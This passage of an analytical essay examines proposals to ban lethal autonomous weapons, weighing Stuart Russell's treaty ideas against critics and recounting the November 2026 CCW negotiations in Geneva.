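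STM had a commercial reason to deny it, but outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because the same aircraft may be able to attack with or without a person choosing the target, and the wreckage looks the same either way. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes similar doubts about two Russian weapons in Ukraine, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet 3. Some analysts doubt that the KUB-BLA has AI-enabled autonomy at all, and the claims about the Lancet come from the state-owned conglomerate that includes its manufacturer. Makers sometimes have reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and to play it down to diplomats, so their statements are poor evidence.

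### Evidence from the battlefield

Autonomous targeting is old. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines in 1943. Weapons can now also recognise targets from camera images, at a far lower price. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no link to an operator and was searching for fuel tanks. That attack is much better evidence of autonomy in combat than the Libyan case, but it involved one drone looking for objects, whereas Russell's scenario involves a swarm looking for people.

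Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that machine learning already allows autonomous weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. They worry that this makes it politically easier to start a war. That danger doesn't depend on mass destruction, so it could arise well before Russell's swarm.

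On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries it had smuggled close to air bases deep inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, each with its own pilot. The attack shows that a determined state can hide drones in ordinary freight and surprise a well-armed enemy, but it still needed a pilot for every drone, which Russell expects autonomy to make unnecessary.

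Of Scharre's four doubts, the one about keeping weapons from terrorists has weakened most. *Drones* (2024), a blog post on the technology, concludes that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced slaughterbots but had cut the cost of precision strikes by a factor of 10 to 100, so that armed groups and even individuals could afford them. O'Neill and his co-authors also expect the war to speed up the spread of more advanced weapons, as people capture and copy them. They point to the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, when 25 drones and missiles got past advanced air defences. Al-Qaeda had failed to damage one of the same sites with car bombs in 2006. Iranian forces reportedly helped with the 2019 attack and may have launched it themselves, so it is only partial evidence of what a non-state actor can do alone.

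Scharre's doubt about large coordinated attacks by terrorists has held up better. In December 2016, a year before he wrote, Islamic State reputedly sent 70 armed drones against Iraqi forces almost simultaneously and halted their operations. That is a large number for an armed group, but Russell's container would hold about 14,000 times as many. Islamic State also controlled territory at the time, which most terrorist groups do not.

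The evidence on defences is mixed. Jamming can bring down many piloted drones by cutting their radio link, but it can't do this to a drone that has no link. Pilots have also got round jamming by steering drones through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes a prototype in Ukraine meant to cut these fibres with spinning razor wire, though nobody knows whether it works. Scharre was right that each new drone prompts a new countermeasure, but cutting fibres would do nothing against an autonomous drone.

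The drones are also difficult to find. Radar can detect most of them at long range, but those that fly very low are harder to detect, according to a 2024 article from NDU Press, the publishing arm of the US National Defense University. Drone swarms will become weapons of mass destruction as states develop them on a massive scale, according to the same article, so campaigners are not alone in holding this view. Defenders have learned a great deal since 2017, but mostly about protecting soldiers, bases and power stations in a country at war, so Weaver's question about an unprepared city in peacetime remains open.

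Scharre doubted that governments would make lethal micro-drones in huge numbers, and that they would want them as weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine's output of about eight million drones a year has made the numbers believable. There is still no public evidence that any government has ordered miniature anti-personnel weapons on that scale, or wants a weapon for killing whole populations. However, a government could build a very large stock of small autonomous weapons for ordinary military reasons, such as needing fewer pilots or getting past jammers. It would then have most of what Russell fears, even if it never intended to.

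## Should such weapons be banned, and could a ban work?

Russell's favourite precedent for a ban is the treaty on biological weapons, because he thinks self-interest led the United States to give those weapons up. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson because they worried that the country's biological weapons programme would succeed. They argued that the weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread, and that somebody would very likely use them against the United States. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that such weapons would reduce American security, and in 1969 he renounced them without waiting for any other country to do the same. Britain then helped to start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention.

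Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that lethal autonomous weapons put the major powers in the same position. The countries with the strongest armed forces have the most to lose from a weapon that anyone can buy in bulk, because it shifts power to rogue states and non-state actors. In Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that he hopes the American and British governments will eventually recognise this argument, which they have accepted once before.

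Many campaigners rely instead on the moral argument that a machine should never decide to kill a person. The Martens Clause in international humanitarian law gives them some support, because it protects people on the basis of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Some senior figures in the arms industry and the military agree with the campaigners. Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, said in 2016 that delegating such decisions to machines was "fundamentally wrong", and Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable. Russell has met officers from several countries and believes they take this responsibility very seriously. But he doubted, as he had in Geneva in 2015, that moral arguments alone would persuade governments.

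### What inspectors would look for

In June 2023, peers asked Russell how anyone could enforce a ban when the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one might be a few lines of code. He agreed that trying to contain the code is "probably futile", since much of it is already public. His ban would therefore apply to physical weapons, not software.

The aim of a ban is to stop mass production. Without a treaty, Russell expects factories to make the weapons in very large numbers and sell them on the international arms market, as they did with landmines before the landmine treaty. With a treaty, he thinks it would be very hard to run a factory of that size in secret, and he doubts that Islamic State could have built one to make millions of weapons. He would copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's system for stopping people from diverting civilian chemicals into weapons, adapting it to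 detect manufacturers who divert civilian products into autonomous weapons on a large scale.

Inspectors would still have to tell a factory making lethal autonomous weapons from one making remotely piloted drones. Checking the software would not be enough, because the owner could replace it after the inspectors left. Russell therefore wants the treaty to require that piloted drones have an "air gap", a physical separation between the onboard computer and the circuits that fire the weapon, so that new software alone could not make them autonomous. Inspectors would also compare the number of piloted weapons with the number of stations from which people can fly them, since a country with a million drones and a few dozen stations could be planning to use the drones autonomously.

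The air gap is the better of these checks. Inspectors could look for it by opening a sample of drones. A government that wanted to cheat would have to alter every drone, which is manageable for a dozen but would take something like a second factory for a million.

Counting stations would reveal much less, because an army may use up its attack drones quickly. Suppose each station launches ten drones a day and gets none back. It would use 3,650 a year, so an army with a million drones in storage and only about 270 stations could plausibly say that it had a year's supply. At that rate, Ukraine's output of about eight million drones a year would need only about 2,200 stations. A low ratio of stations to drones would be suspicious in peacetime but would prove very little in a long war.

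The ban would not stop a small group from buying civilian drones and converting them into autonomous weapons. Russell accepts this, since it would be more effective at that scale to have humans pilot the drones. His treaty is meant to prevent a massacre by a million drones, and the police and intelligence services would still be responsible for dealing with an attack by 20.

It would also depend on governments letting inspectors in. At present outsiders often have little to go on except what manufacturers and diplomats say, which would be a poor basis for enforcing a treaty. When Russell discussed Turkey's Kargu drone at a CCW meeting in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador accused the international community of slander and said that nobody had ever claimed the drone was autonomous. Russell had saved the original advertisements, which he says promised autonomous hits on human targets. He was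 still waiting for the ambassador's reply when he spoke to the Lords a month later.

### Which weapons to ban

A week before Russell gave evidence, Richard Moyes, who coordinates the Stop Killer Robots coalition, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he wanted two prohibitions. One would cover weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, such as one that keeps learning what counts as a target after launch. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. He would allow missile defences and regulate other autonomous weapons by limiting how long they operate and over what area.

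Moyes gave the example of sentry guns on the Korean border, which can target people autonomously, although nobody was using them that way. Lord Hamilton asked whether he would still ban such guns if North Korea built an identical system. Moyes said yes. He admitted that they would be useful to an army but said the same was true of anti-personnel landmines, and the countries that banned landmines had rejected the argument that extra technology could make them acceptable. He thinks reducing people to data and "processing them for death" is wrong whoever does it. A government that expects an invasion may find this hard to accept, which is the difficulty Russell saw in relying on morality.

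Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence alongside Moyes, gave an example of a defensive weapon that could also be used to attack. A German system called MANTIS shoots down incoming mortar shells, which he thinks is fine. But according to the manufacturer's small print, it can also work out where a shell came from. If it were set to fire back automatically, it could hit a village. Inspectors at the factory would see the same machine either way, so a treaty would need rules on how armed forces use such systems as well as on what they buy. Russell's proposals are much better suited to small drones, which he would rather nobody made.

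### A ban on small weapons only

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, to see whether a friendly discussion would achieve more than the public argument had. They made no progress at first, but then began to consider a limited ban. It would require autonomous weapons to have a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out the small anti-personnel weapons that Russell fears most.

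The precedent for a ban is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. An engineer in Russia had designed a musket ball to blow up inside its victim, and the country's diplomats feared an arms race. They called a meeting that banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell says the ban still holds, at least approximately.

A minimum size for autonomous weapons would make large swarms harder to transport. A single shipping container might just hold a million drones four centimetres across. If the treaty banned drones smaller than a football, an attacker would need well over a hundred containers for a million of them, and each drone would probably cost more. The major powers could still keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell told the Lords that an autonomous submarine will not become a weapon of mass destruction, since there are few civilians underwater,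 though it raises other problems, such as accidental escalation.

Even so, he regards this as a fallback, "better than nothing". Adopting it would in practice mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill. He also expects manufacturers to push constantly against the limit as they compete to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and he thinks a black market would probably appear. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked well partly because they are morally simple. For example, they forbid irritant and anaesthetic chemicals in war even though many countries let their own police use them.

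Russell relies on moral stigma to make governments comply with a ban once they have agreed to it, though he doesn't expect moral arguments to persuade them to negotiate one. That is a reasonable position. But his argument about mass destruction supports the limited ban much more strongly than the total one, because it does not apply to autonomous submarines or fighter aircraft. To justify banning those as well, he needs the moral argument or a separate one about stability.

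### Britain's case against a treaty

The British government has long said that it does not want weapons that kill without human involvement. Lord Astor told Parliament in 2013 that the Ministry of Defence had "no intention of developing" systems that operate without human intervention. In Geneva in 2021, Britain opposed any system without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", saying that such a system could not comply with international humanitarian law. By this argument, a new treaty is unnecessary because existing law already forbids such weapons.

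This argument has some merit, because existing law already covers weapons not yet invented, whereas a treaty written around today's technology could soon be out of date. A new treaty would also bind only the countries that joined it.

Russell replied that by this reasoning the world needs no new arms control treaties. The law on how to fight also does little about his main worry. Britain might lawfully use a small drone that reliably tells soldiers from civilians, but someone else could use the same model to kill a city's population. Russell therefore asked why Britain should oppose a binding ban on weapons it had promised never to use.

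He could explain this only by Britain's unusually demanding definition of autonomy. He told the Lords that this definition also makes a treaty hard to draft. Negotiators can start with a broad definition and ban only the autonomous weapons that meet certain conditions, but adding conditions doesn't help if no weapon meets the definition in the first place. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, suggested that Britain might be the victim of pedantry. Russell added that he had always found the British to be acting in good faith.

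Russell also thought little of the existing voluntary standards. In February 2023 the United States had published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Apart from its requirement on nuclear weapons, he said, almost everything in it applied equally well to "the manufacture and sale of sandwiches". He doubted that laboratories could test a weapon for compliance with all of the law. They can test whether it recognises a civilian, but it is far harder to test whether it can judge if an attack is necessary or if the harm to civilians would be excessive, because both depend on the wider military situation.

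The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It told the Government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, to keep people in control of them, and to lead efforts to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. It also wanted faster progress towards an effective international instrument, though it did not insist on a binding treaty. In its reply in February 2024, the Government declined to adopt a definition and maintained that existing international humanitarian law was the right framework, so Russell's complaint still stood.

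### Would the other side cheat?

Robert Trager, a political scientist at UCLA, doubts that a ban would hold. In Issues' *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell's article from summer 2022, he argues that major powers rarely give up an important military technology without a substitute. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons, which they thought more effective for the same purpose. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty with a large secret programme, but this did little harm to the other members' security because they could still rely on their nuclear weapons.

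This is a serious problem for Russell's favourite precedent. Trager adds that major powers have accepted only fairly unintrusive inspections, and have trusted them only where a missed violation would not matter much. Russell wants foreign inspectors to look inside a country's drones, which is quite intrusive. He also believes the weapons might be decisive in war, in which case a missed violation would matter a great deal.

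The objection is weaker for small anti-personnel weapons than for autonomous weapons in general. Russell's treaty would still allow piloted drones, which can do many of the same jobs. But these drones are least reliable under heavy jamming, and an air gap would prevent an army from solving that problem with a software update that makes them autonomous.

Trager would have governments first try to stop autonomous weapons from spreading, particularly the most advanced and effective ones, and then build norms against using them. He says this is what happened with nuclear weapons, where the non-proliferation system came long before the treaty that prohibits them. The major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that gave the weapons up. He admits the approach might not work.

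The plan is more realistic about what the major powers will accept, but it best suits the weapons that are least likely to spread anyway. O'Neill and his co-authors at RUSI expect complex systems costing billions to stay with the wealthiest states, and simple ones to spread very easily. Non-proliferation would also leave the major powers free to mass-produce small weapons for themselves, which Russell wants to prevent.

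### Geneva, November 2026

Since 2014 governments have argued about autonomous weapons under the CCW, where a single country can block a decision. A former UN disarmament chief recalls in Issues that everyone thought the CCW "a perfect fit" for the subject. One of its protocols had already banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fully developed them.

By the time the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, most countries wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 such countries by the middle of that week, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to the Japanese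 news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for the fastest timetable, with a draft protocol within a year, though their proposal named no specific prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, suggested allowing two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States argued for a non-binding document, which countries could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

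| Text | What countries would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries' proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

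Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the conference never formally adopted one. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so countries continued informally behind closed doors. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, like the United States, resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

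Supporters of a treaty steadily made concessions through the last night. By Løvold's account, at about two in the morning they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been dropped, and an hour later negotiators announced a deal.

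The Associated Press reported on ABC News that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground", while Agence France-Presse reported that countries had agreed to "open a path" to an agreement, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The adopted wording falls between these two accounts. Under it, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how countries should put that law into practice. The group must also recommend its legal form, including whether the CCW's members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

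This goes slightly further than the previous mandate, from 2023, under which the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The experts can now write the instrument itself, but they do not have to make it binding or prohibit anything. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

The elements they will build on concern how armed forces use the weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, these elements call for responsible human command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to switch a weapon off where feasible. They also state that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. These rules are sensible, but none would limit how many weapons a country makes or sells, which is what Russell asked for.

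Russell predicted in 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the General Assembly, where one country cannot block a majority. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by majority vote in 1996, after the treaty had stalled in a forum that required consensus. But it has still not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not. Russia and the United States could refuse to join a treaty on autonomous weapons that a majority wrote without them.

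For now the work stays in Geneva, where the expert group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. It will meet for ten more days in 2028 before reporting to the CCW's members. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so any one country can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.
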